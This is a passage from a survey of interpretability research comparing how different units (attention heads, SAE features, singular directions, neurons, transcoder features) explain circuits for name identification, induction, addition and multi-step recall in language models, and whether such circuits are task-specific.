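Kissane and colleagues conclude that the signal depends solely on the side of "and", but the 43% means other cues could also contribute. The patched outputs still contain some useful information, such as the fact that a name has occurred twice, and "alongside" may partly activate the same features because it also joins two names. It is safer to conclude that the side of "and" is the main part of the signal.

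The 2022 measurements are still valid, and only the description of the signal needs to change. In these prompts "and" joins the two names, so swapping the names also changes which side of "and" the repeated name is on, and Wang and colleagues could not have told the two changes apart that way. The final test replaced the output of whole attention layers, a coarser unit than heads, so someone studying heads could have run it in 2022. The features were useful for suggesting which word to change.

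### Dictionaries built from known properties

A dictionary can also help researchers measure how well SAE features capture the task. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built a reference dictionary from three known properties of each prompt: the answer, the repeated name and the order of the names. They approximated an activation a as

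a ≈ ā + u(answer) + u(repeated name) + u(order),

where ā is the average over all prompts. Each u is the average over the prompts that share one property, such as the answer "Mary", minus ā. To change the answer from "Mary" to "Anna", they subtracted the vector for "Mary" and added the one for "Anna".

They compared such edits with swapping in the whole activation from a prompt that had the new property. The two interventions led to the same predicted token in over 80% of cases. This supports the head-level account, because three simple properties are enough to describe the activations throughout the circuit. The agreement does not show whether "order" means the sequence of names or the side of "and", for the same reason as before.

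SAE features controlled the model less well. Makelov and colleagues trained some SAEs only on IOI prompts and could change the order and, to a small extent, the answer by changing two to six features. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features before the effect was measurable, and did no better than a baseline SAE trained on IOI prompts with its directions fixed at random. The researchers did not tune their SAEs extensively, so later ones might do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that an interpretable feature is also useful for controlling the model.

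The features described the heads more successfully. In every head of the circuit, the features that Makelov and colleagues could interpret were consistent with the role that Wang and colleagues had assigned to that head. The absence of a feature was less informative than its presence. The queries of name mover 10.0 contain both the answer and the repeated name, perhaps because the name movers in layer 9 have already written the answer to the same position. The SAEs reliably found features for individual answers but very few for individual repeated names, although removing either one from the queries changed the logit difference by about 0.5.

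The vectors for the answers were slightly longer, and Makelov and colleagues suspected that this was why the SAEs missed the repeated names, an effect they call feature occlusion. When they shrank the answer vectors, the SAEs found more features for repeated names. A researcher who relied on the SAEs alone would conclude that the repeated name hardly matters to this head, although ablation shows that it matters about as much as the answer.

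### Dividing a head into singular directions

A third way to look inside the heads uses the weights and needs no dictionary. When a head at position i reads from position j, its attention score depends on the product of its query and key matrices. A singular value decomposition splits this product into 64 terms in GPT-2 small. Leaving out constants, the score is

σ₁(u₁·xᵢ)(v₁·xⱼ) + σ₂(u₂·xᵢ)(v₂·xⱼ) + … + σ₆₄(u₆₄·xᵢ)(v₆₄·xⱼ),

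where xᵢ and xⱼ are the head's inputs at the two positions. Each term pairs one direction at the position the head writes to with one direction at the position it reads from.

Rotating a head's queries and keys changes its individual coordinates but not these directions. However, the method requires all the u's to be perpendicular to one another, and all the v's as well, while the model's concepts may not be perpendicular.

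Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that a head usually needs only a few of its 64 terms to attend to a token. They treated the largest set of terms that adds up to zero or less as noise, and the rest as signal. If the terms are 12, 7, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the last four add up to −1, so the signal is 12 and 7. Across 256 IOI prompts, the signal typically consisted of 20 terms or fewer, and often two or three. The S-inhibition head 8.6 repeatedly used about six. A previous token head mainly used one, and a duplicate token head used many, which makes sense if it has to compare two tokens in full.

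They then started at the three name movers and looked for earlier heads that wrote along these directions. Following the most frequent connections gave a set of heads with a precision of 0.52 and a recall of 0.69 against the 2022 circuit. If these figures refer to all 26 heads in that circuit, the trace includes 18 of them and about 17 others. One added head, 2.8, attends to the verb and feeds both a previous token head and head 8.6. Another, 4.3, attends to the final preposition and the token before it.

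The trace depends on arbitrary cutoffs and may include heads that help with any text, so the extra heads do not necessarily mean that the original circuit is wrong. But when Franco and Crovella removed individual signals, they found that almost all the connections they tested helped the model, and strengthening the signals improved its performance. The interventions barely changed the residual stream, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain these effects.

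The trace also casts doubt on an assumption in the head-level account. Wang and colleagues concentrated on the name movers' queries because they reasoned that the keys at "Mary" probably contained little task-specific information, since "Mary" comes early in the sentence. Franco and Crovella found that heads in early layers write important information to the answer's position, and that the name movers use this information to find that position. One example is the feature for the second member of a pair in Ge and colleagues' circuit.

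In *Beyond Components* (November 2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi extended the approach to the matrices that determine what heads copy and to the MLP blocks. They trained a mask to keep as few singular directions as possible while preserving the model's predictions. With about 9% of the directions kept, accuracy on IOI was 70%, compared with 79% for the full model.

They then found several directions in name mover 9.6 with different apparent roles. The first singular direction responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any other, whatever the task. The seventh separates names from actions, averaging +3.52 for names and −4.44 for words such as "went" and "gave". The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at their first mention. In one prompt it reached 5.22 at the first "Kevin" and 2.07 at the second.

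None of these three directions seems to distinguish between the names. In "Jerry and Mary went to the school. Mary gave a raspberry to", the seventh direction has nearly the same value at "Jerry" (2.87) as at "Mary" (2.78). The three directions could help the head find names, while other directions carry the information about which name to copy. This is a hypothesis, because Ahmad and colleagues described the directions by the tokens that activate them and have not yet established what each one causes.

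### A separate circuit for each prompt

Wang and colleagues averaged their measurements over many prompts. If half the prompts use one mechanism and half use another, the average will contain parts of both and look like a single circuit. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, February 2026) avoids this problem by tracing each prompt separately.

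Their method defines a possible signal as the part of an earlier component's output that lies along one singular direction of a later head. For each token that the head attends to, they remove signals one at a time, starting with the most influential, until the attention falls below a threshold. They make the removed signals the edges of the circuit, then repeat the procedure for the heads that wrote those signals. This takes one run of the model on a single prompt. On GPT-2 small, the circuits averaged 85 nodes and 154 edges.

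The researchers then compared the circuits of different prompts by how many edges and directions they shared. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly into one group for each name order, and other differences in wording had no clear effect. In Pythia-160M, the circuits formed many smaller groups that followed the wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". So the effect of name order on how a model does the task does not hold for language models in general.

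Franco and colleagues found that many signals in GPT-2 small were the same whether the correct name came first or second in the prompt, but the signals that reached name mover head 9.9 were very different. In the answer-second prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". Head 8.6 wrote a matching signal at the final "to", so head 9.9 attended to "Kelly". In an answer-first prompt, the signals had vaguer descriptions, such as tokens in parallel structures that mirror an earlier element.

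Ge and colleagues had found much the same answer-second mechanism with SAE features two years earlier. The agreement is valuable because the methods have different weaknesses. An SAE can produce features that reflect its training objective rather than the model, whereas singular directions come directly from the model's weights. The answer-first mechanism is less certain because the two studies' descriptions of it agree only loosely.

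The labels deserve some caution in both cases. Franco and colleagues counted a signal as interpretable if its description fitted the text that activated it better than it fitted random text. By this lenient standard, 63% of the signals in GPT-2 small were interpretable, compared with 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. The circuits also stop at the MLP blocks, because the method does not trace what causes the blocks' outputs.

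Franco and colleagues gave IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese to mGPT, a multilingual model, and found the same combination of shared heads and different signals across languages. The circuits grouped first by name order and then by language. Circuits for more closely related languages tended to be more similar, although four languages provide only six pairs to compare.

The number of IOI circuits in GPT-2 small therefore depends on what the nodes and edges are. A list of heads gives one circuit that covers both orders reasonably well, while a graph that also specifies the signals gives at least two. The list may be enough for deciding which heads to ablate, but predicting how the model will respond to a new sentence structure requires the signals, because replacing "and" affects the information the heads pass on, which the list doesn't include.

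### Heads that lower the right answer

The original circuit surprisingly includes negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to "Mary" and lower its logit. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads help by making the model's predictions less confident, because training penalizes confident mistakes heavily.

The conflict may instead come from the choice of unit. In the two-number network described earlier, one coordinate raised the output by 3 and the other lowered it by 1. After a rotation, a single unit raised the output by 2 and no unit lowered it. The name movers and negative name movers could likewise be one unit that the division into heads splits in two. If the name movers add 3 points to the logit difference and the negative name movers subtract 1, a unit made of all five heads adds 2.

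Some evidence supports judging heads by their sum. Chughtai and colleagues studied how Pythia-2.8B completes "The Colosseum is in the country of". Some heads raise the scores of words related to the Colosseum, including "Rome" and "Italy", while others raise the scores of many country names. Neither group gives a precise answer by itself, but together they favor "Italy". Both groups raise the right answer's score, though, so the example does not explain why a head would consistently lower it.

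Two facts also favor keeping the two kinds of head separate. Mixing attention heads would change what the model computes, whereas rotating the axes of the two-number network did not change its computation. Head 11.10 also comes two layers after name movers 9.6 and 9.9, so its output can depend on theirs, which a single unit with a fixed output could not represent.

The SAEs that Kissane and colleagues trained provide weak evidence for the same view. Their features could combine all the heads in a layer, yet the researchers still found features in GPT-2 small for copy suppression, which means lowering the logit of a token that appeared earlier. Wang and colleagues also saw early signs of negative heads in other tasks, which would be surprising if these heads were only the other half of a mechanism for IOI.

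A direct test would measure the contributions of the name movers and the negative heads on each prompt. If the negative heads always cancel the same fraction of the name movers' effect, the two groups can be treated as one unit without losing information. If the fraction changes with the model's confidence, as the hedging explanation suggests, they are two mechanisms that need separate descriptions. Until this is tested, calling the negative heads a separate mechanism is an interpretation, although the effect of each head has been measured.

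### The head-level claims under finer units

The table compares the main claims of the 2022 account with the later evidence.

| Question | Claim based on heads | Evidence from finer units | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the model do the task? | Mainly in 26 heads of seven classes | Ge and colleagues and Franco and Crovella recover many of the same heads and add others | Kept, with a longer list |
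| What are the steps? | Detect the repeated name, avoid it, copy the other | The features that Makelov and colleagues could interpret match the roles of the heads | Kept |
| What is the position signal? | The position of the repeated name's first mention | Mainly which side of "and" it was on, according to Kissane and colleagues | Revised |
| Does the answer's own position matter? | Its keys probably contain little task-specific information | Earlier heads mark the answer, for example as the second item in a pair | Dropped |
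| Is there one circuit or several? | One circuit for both name orders | Franco and colleagues find shared heads but different signals for each order | Revised |
| Is a name mover a single part? | Each one attends to a name and copies it | Ahmad and colleagues find several directions in head 9.6, with causal roles still untested | Kept as a summary of its effect |
| Do some heads oppose the answer? | Two heads lower its logit | The effect is real, but it may be part of a larger unit | Measurement kept, interpretation open |

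## Induction, addition and two-step recall seen through different units

For most behaviors other than indirect object identification, studies that use different units also use different models, test data or measures of success, and the effect of any of these differences can be mistaken for an effect of the unit.

### Two induction heads that seemed redundant

Olsson and colleagues noticed that models contain many induction heads, which all appear to continue repeated patterns in the same way. GPT-2 small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5.

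Kissane and colleagues compared heads 5.1 and 5.5 by reading the ten SAE features most closely associated with each. The features for head 5.1 responded to longer matches, such as "A B C … A B", where two tokens in a row have recurred before the model predicts C. This suggested that head 5.1 specializes in long prefixes (two or more matching tokens), while head 5.5 mostly handles short ones.

They then tested the idea without SAEs by measuring each head's induction score, its average attention to the token that induction would predict. On random tokens with a single matching token, head 5.1 scored below 0.3 and head 5.5 about 0.7. With two or more matching tokens, head 5.1's score rose above 0.7. In a second test, they took long-prefix examples from ordinary text and replaced one token so that only the last token of the prefix still matched. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while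 head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

Both heads perform induction, as the original label implied, but they are not interchangeable. The usual test data explain why they had looked redundant better than the choice of unit does, since the tests that separated them measured whole heads. The standard test repeats a long sequence of random tokens, so from the second token of the repeat onward, at least two tokens in a row match, and both heads score well. Someone studying only heads could have found the difference by varying the length of the match, but the idea of varying it came from the features, as did the idea of varying the word "and" in indirect object identification.

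Features can also divide induction by the token it predicts. In a two-layer model, Kissane and colleagues found a feature that predicts "board" by induction, for instance at the second "black" in a text that has already mentioned a blackboard. In a million tokens, it missed 68 cases that fit the pattern, but "board" was clearly the wrong prediction in those, often because another token had a stronger match. The researchers found hundreds of such features, each for a different predicted token. The two heads in GPT-2 small instead divide induction by the length of the match, and neither division is simply a finer version of the other.

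### Two studies of heads that disagree

Conclusions can differ just as much when the unit stays the same. Olsson and colleagues had linked induction heads to in-context learning, the ability to use information in the prompt without changing the weights. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) also studied heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, but concluded that a different kind matters most.

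These are function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt lists pairs of opposites, such as "hot: cold" and "big: small", and ends with "up:". To find heads that encode "give the opposite", a researcher shuffles the answers so that the examples no longer show the task, then replaces one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. The head's function vector score is how much this replacement helps the model give the right answer.

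Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads and function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, taking the top 2% of heads by each score. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the others. But the scores were correlated. In most models, function vector heads ranked at around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and induction heads ranked about as high on function vector score.

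This correlation can make ablation results misleading, because removing the top induction heads also removes some heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated their ablations while leaving the top heads of the other kind in place. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples by about as little as removing random heads did, while removing function vector heads still lowered it substantially.

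The studies disagree mainly because Olsson and colleagues used a different measure. They compared how well a model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th, which shows how much the extra context helps. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure on models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function vector heads, although the gap narrowed in larger models. The comparison on task accuracy also depends on model size, since the two kinds of head had similar effects in the smallest model. If one study had used heads and the other SAE features, readers could easily have blamed the unit for a difference that came mostly from the measure.

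A head's label can also depend on when in training researchers examine it. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function vector heads start out as induction heads, then lose their induction scores as their function vector scores rise, and they never saw the reverse. They speculate that induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

### Three accounts of 36 + 59

Published accounts of how models do addition sound incompatible. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes addition in terms of neurons, based on four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. Patching showed that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the final "=", where MLP blocks in the second half of the model produce the answer. The 200 most influential neurons in each of 16 layers were enough for high faithfulness.

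Researchers plotted each neuron's activation for every pair of numbers and compared the plots with a list of simple rules, such as "the result is between 150 and 180" or "the first number is even". For each operation, 91% of the 3,200 neurons matched at least one rule. On 36 + 59, one neuron might respond to results from 90 to 100 and another to results ending in 5. Each raises the logits of several answers, but 95 is the only answer whose logit they both raise. A neuron that responds to an even first number can't favor an answer by itself, but later neurons can use its output.

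Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm. When they removed all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on prompts that fit the rule fell by an average of 29 points from 95%, a larger drop than on other prompts. Removing the neurons for several applicable rules at once reduced accuracy much more. However, the researchers chose the rules by inspecting the plots, so a different list of rules might have grouped the neurons differently.

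Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described the same task in terms of directions. They found that models represent a number a approximately as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …],

with a cosine and a sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C maps these nine values into the residual stream. The result is a line combined with four circles, which the researchers call a generalized helix. Each circle works like a clock face with T hours, and the model adds two numbers by adding their angles:

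| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | The result is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | The result is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | The result ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | The result is 95 |

The last circle alone could identify the answer, but neighboring numbers are only 3.6 degrees apart on it. The circles with shorter periods help separate them.

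In GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, Kantamneni and Tegmark patched the fitted helix into the residual stream at the first number. This raised the logit of the right answer by up to 7.21, compared with 8.34 for patching the whole state and 6.13 for patching nine principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition. They also found that attention heads move both numbers' helices to the last token, where MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum and later blocks turn it into logits. They could not isolate how the neurons add the angles.

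The third account uses transcoder features. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced behaviors in Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder of 30 million features. An online review of the paper describes "lookup table" features for addition. One is active when the inputs end in 6 and 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. On 36 + 59, this feature would supply the last digit, and others would need to supply the tens.

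*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts earlier work into an algorithmic camp, which includes the trigonometric account, and an opposing camp that favors heuristics. But these accounts overlap and could describe parts of the same computation. The lookup feature handles one pair of digits, one neuron handles every pair whose sum ends in 5, and the period-10 circle covers all possible last digits.

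Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark, so different models cannot explain their disagreement. This reasoning does not extend to Claude, because none of these studies used neurons or directions to trace it.

### The same addition neurons in three units

Two studies from 2026 allow a direct comparison. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used both directions and neurons to study Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums.

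They first used distributed alignment search to find subspaces at the last token. Just before the MLP block in layer 18, they could change the starting month or the number of months separately with over 95% accuracy. Just after the block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could change the answer instead. Patching the answer's subspace from the August question into an ordinary sum tended to make the model output 14, or sometimes 114. The model evidently computes 6 + 8 = 14 and only later converts 14 into February.

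They then looked for neurons in that block whose output lies largely within the subspace for the sum, and found 28 out of 14,336. Setting these neurons to zero lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Removing all the other neurons in the block instead left accuracy at 86%. The 28 neurons form groups that respond with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group writes to the circle with the same period.

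One of the period-5 neurons shows how the accounts fit together. Its activation is the product of two expansions of the block's input. On questions about hours, one expansion is active when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and the other when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5. Viewed alone, the neuron follows the kind of rule that Nikankin and colleagues cataloged. But its output is a vector in the plane of the period-5 circle, and the vectors from all the period-5 neurons add up to one that points to the sum, so the heuristics in this layer are the individual steps by which the model adds angles.

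The multiplication may also help with the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not explain. Adding two arrows of equal length gives an arrow halfway between them, not one at the sum of their angles. To get the sum, a model could use the identity

cos(x + y) = cos(x) cos(y) − sin(x) sin(y),

which requires products. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons read one number in each expansion and multiply the results. On ordinary sums, both expansions respond to both numbers, so the details there are less clear. GPT-J's MLP blocks have no such multiplication and would need another way to compute the products.

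Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a third unit, the features of public transcoders. Most of the features that write to the subspace for the sum were close copies of the 28 neurons, and only these copies had strong effects on addition. Removing the copies' contributions lowered accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, similar to the drop that Feucht and colleagues found with neurons. The transcoders also contained features that matched the neurons less closely and had weaker effects. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider these features artifacts of training.

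The agreement is strong evidence that the units describe one mechanism, but the methods made some of that agreement likely. Both studies selected neurons or features that write to a subspace that distributed alignment search had already found. This selection did not guarantee that so few neurons would account for most of the effect, or that their activation periods would match the circles they write to.

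The figure of 28 doesn't contradict the 3,200 neurons in the earlier account either, because Feucht and colleagues removed neurons from only one layer, while Nikankin and colleagues looked for neurons across 16 layers that could do the task together. The 28 also seem to leave out part of the mechanism. When Feucht and colleagues kept only those neurons in the layer, most of the new errors were on sums of two large numbers, and they suspect that their selection missed some neurons with long periods.

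Looking only at directions could have suggested the wrong computation. Llama represents months in a circle, which would allow it to find February by moving six steps around from August. But Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find such a circle for the answer at the last token until layers 22 to 25, after the addition. They also found that many wrong answers arise after the addition. When they patched from months questions that the model answered incorrectly into ordinary sums, the model gave the correct sum 63% of the time.

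In *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) reached yet another conclusion by disabling each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-7B. Disabling one head in layer 17 lowered accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Accuracy fell about as much on sums without carrying as on sums with carrying, so they hypothesized that the head stores what the model has memorized about single-digit sums.

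The same result would follow if the head only brought the numbers to the last token. Yu and Ananiadou found that disabling the head weakened later neurons that promote the answer. For 3 + 5, the activation of a neuron associated with "8", "eight" and "huit" fell from 6.21 to 0.95. That neuron might have been missing a stored fact or only one of the numbers, and ablating a whole head cannot distinguish these explanations. Yu and Ananiadou report the same mechanism in GPT-J, where Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the important heads carry the numbers and that MLP blocks do most of the addition. Here the choice of unit does seem to have influenced the conclusion.

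### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have memorized the answer, or it could first work out that Dallas is in Texas. The transcoder circuit contains the second route. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which work with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The circuit also contains a shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" that skips Texas.

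The researchers labeled and grouped the features before intervening on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but had little effect on a group that promotes capitals in general. Suppressing the features for "capital" did the opposite. They then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is hard to explain unless the state features affect which capital it chooses.

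This is good evidence for an intermediate step on this prompt, but the prompt is one where Lindsey and colleagues' method worked. They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They also warn that the method itself guarantees some of the effects of one feature on another, so they rely most on changes in the model's answers.

Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis with neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They found 257 neurons with high attribution scores for the Dallas question, then picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These formed six groups that matched the earlier categories:

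| Group | Neurons |
|---|---|
| Capital | 6 |
| State | 6 |
| Dallas | 2 |
| Texas | 2 |
| Say a capital | 4 |
| Say Austin | 3 |

The researchers multiplied the activations in each group of neurons by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" changed the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' labels. For instance, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. The "state" group may be an exception because other neurons can replace it or because the model does not need it.

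The match with the earlier categories is weak evidence on its own, although Arora and colleagues call it striking. They knew the earlier result when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons by hand, and the other 234 may include groups that do not fit it. Three of the categories also correspond to words in the question and a fourth to the answer, so neurons related to those words would probably appear in almost any circuit for this prompt. The labels are also imprecise, since the description of one "Dallas" neuron refers mainly to Houston.

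The Texas group is more informative because Texas appears in neither the question nor the answer. A model might activate Texas neurons whenever it reads "Dallas" without using them, but the steering result suggests that it uses them here. The test has some flexibility, because the researchers could choose a different factor for each group. It is also less demanding than the California test, because multiplying the activations of Texas neurons can remove or exaggerate Texas but cannot insert another state.

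Better evidence comes from a test on 50 similar questions. Arora and colleagues took the neuron with the highest attribution score in the "say a capital" group and varied its activation between zero and twice its normal value. For most of the questions, changing this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". The state therefore seems to be available inside the model even when it isn't the answer given.

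Both studies found the intermediate step and a partly separate process for naming a capital. The neuron study used no dictionary, so the Texas step is less likely to be merely a product of the transcoder. But they used different models, so Claude could still combine these steps differently from Llama. A stronger comparison would trace the same prompts in one model using both neurons and transcoder features, and have people who have not seen the feature circuit group the neurons.

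## Whether a circuit belongs to one task, by size of unit

When researchers talk about "the addition circuit", they usually assume that the model uses the same parts for different sums and needs those parts less for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani call these properties consistency and specificity. They found that circuits of components are consistent but not specific, and that the reverse is true for circuits of neurons.

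### Measuring consistency and specificity

The experiments used five models with about 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. The six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colors of objects, and an easy and a hard set of multiple-choice science questions.

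For each of 1,000 examples per task, Li and Subramani scored every component and kept the top 10%. In their main setting, the task's circuit contains every component that appears in at least half of these example circuits. They then did the same with MLP neurons. If Cᵢ is the circuit for example i and S is the task's circuit, consistency is

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|.

Suppose three sums have the circuits {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, E} and {A, B, F, G}. Only A, B and C appear in at least half of them, so they form the task's circuit. They make up 3/4, 3/4 and 2/4 of the three circuits, so reuse, the average of these fractions, is 67%.

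To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated a task's own circuit and then each of the other tasks' circuits:

specificity gap = accuracy lost without the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost without another task's circuit.

For example, a model might lose 80 points on addition when the addition circuit is removed, and 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 points when the other five circuits are removed one at a time. The average loss for the other five is 40 points, so the gap is 40 points. If removing each of the other circuits also lowered the addition score by 80 points, the gap would be 0, and there would be little reason to call any one of the six the addition circuit.

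### Components, neurons and features

The table gives the results at the 10% setting. Apart from reuse, the figures are averages over models and tasks.

| Measure | Components | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Necessity, integrated gradients | 0.56 | 0.49 |
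| Necessity, relevance patching | 0.11 | 0.50 |

These results use zero ablation, but mean ablation gave the same conclusion, with gaps of 1.6 points for components and 36.1 for neurons under integrated gradients. Overlap between two circuits is the share of units in either circuit that are in both. Neuron circuits for different tasks overlapped by at most 0.19, except for those of the two sets of science questions (0.35 to 0.56). In the Gemma models, component circuits for different tasks overlapped by 0.62 to 1.00 under integrated gradients. The component circuits for Boolean logic and IOI were identical, so one could not tell from the list of components whether the task was evaluating "true and false" or choosing between two names.

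Li and Subramani also tested SAE features in Gemma 2 2B, using one public dictionary for the residual stream after each layer. Average reuse was 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons. Most of the difference came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. The specificity gap was 28.3% of baseline accuracy for features, 29.7% for neurons and −0.2% for components. A learned dictionary therefore made little difference to specificity once the unit was as small as a neuron.

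The feature circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits (226 features against 2,242 neurons on average), but much of this difference probably comes from the cutoff. For each example, Li and Subramani kept 10% of the features with a nonzero score, or at most about 3,100, but 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000. The result therefore does not contradict Arora and colleagues' finding that neuron circuits can be as small as feature circuits.

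### How much of the contrast comes from the MLP blocks

Only 26 of Gemma 2 2B's 234 components are MLP blocks, and an average example circuit found with integrated gradients contains 20 to 24 of them. If the method picked 22 blocks and two heads at random for every example, each block would appear in about 85% of the example circuits, so all 26 would enter the task's circuit. Reuse would be 22/24, or 92%, and every task would have the same circuit. Measured reuse was 91–100%, so high reuse in Gemma is weak evidence that the model solves a task consistently.

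Llama 3.2 3B provides better evidence. Its addition circuit contains all 28 MLP blocks and about 29 of the model's 672 heads. The circuit for a single addition example has about 42 heads. If the method picked them at random, hardly any head would appear in the circuits for half of the examples.

Ablating the top components also removes far more of the model than ablating the top neurons. Removing 22 MLP blocks from Gemma disables about 200,000 neurons, roughly 90 times as many as the average neuron circuit contains. If that leaves the model unable to do any of the tasks, every circuit will seem equally important to every task, and the gap will be close to 0. Removing so many blocks also affects the necessity score, because the four that remain are too few for a matching control outside the circuit.

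Results at other cutoffs suggest that the amount removed matters. The gap for neurons fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when Li and Subramani kept the top 30% of neurons instead of the top 10%. When they kept only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Even at that cutoff, ablating the addition circuit removes two whole MLP blocks from Gemma 2 2B, or about 18,400 neurons. A fairer comparison would match the number of neurons removed or the damage to the circuit's own task. Without one, it is unclear whether the choice of unit explains all of the 29-point difference between components and neurons.

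### Why removing the IOI circuit does nothing

Some neuron circuits are not specific to their task. In Gemma 2 2B, removing the neuron circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) hardly affects the model's accuracy on IOI. This may be because neuron circuits contain no attention heads, which perform most of the known computation for IOI in GPT-2 small. Removing the neuron circuit for Boolean logic also has little effect on accuracy, but the model is already close to chance on that task.

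The results for features suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Residual stream features can represent what the heads have written, but accuracy stayed at 100% when Li and Subramani removed the 256 features in the IOI circuit. When they instead removed each example's own top features, the correct name became at least 160,000 times less likely. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

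We would expect low reuse of features across examples if a feature for "Mary" is active only when Mary is in the sentence. Few examples share a name, so a circuit made of features that recur in half of the examples will leave out the features for names. A name mover head copies whichever name it attends to, so it can appear in every example's circuit. The model could therefore be applying one rule to every sentence, rather than using a new method for each, and feature reuse would still be low because the features that represent the content change.

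### Heads that do belong to one task

Component circuits also contain some task-specific parts. In a May 2026 version of the study, Li and Subramani compared the circuits for pairs of tasks and removed only the components in one task's circuit but not the other's. In Llama 3.2 3B, removing the components found only in the addition circuit lowered performance by about 83 points on addition and 18 on other tasks. The difference between the two drops was much smaller for multiple-choice questions. These task-specific components made up 15–30% of a circuit, so ranking components by importance alone mixes them with ones that many tasks need.

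Bair and colleagues found stronger specificity by studying only heads and excluding the "universal" ones. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, one of the models that Li and Subramani studied, removing five heads lowered accuracy by 40.8 points on school math problems but by only 1.3 on general benchmarks. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing heads found with those math problems also lowered the score on a separate arithmetic test by 60.2 points. A unit as large as a head can therefore be both consistent and specific, at least for math. The low specificity of component circuits seems to come more from whole MLP blocks, and from keeping so many components, than from heads.

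Whether a circuit appears to belong to one task also depends on what counts as a different task. Bair and colleagues looked for heads specific to hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, all three subjects and a general-knowledge test in the same multiple-choice format depended on the same one or two heads. Removing one of these heads reduced scores on all the tests to near chance but preserved general language ability. Testing only biology questions could have made a head that handles multiple-choice questions look specific to biology. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) raises a similar concern about its own comparison of two tasks that both end in yes or no, since the shared heads may process the evidence or only the answer.

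### Reuse as a finding

Li and Subramani also consider a more favorable reading of their results, in which a model learns a few general operations and applies them to many tasks. This reuse could be part of how the model generalizes, which would make the shared parts worth studying in their own right.

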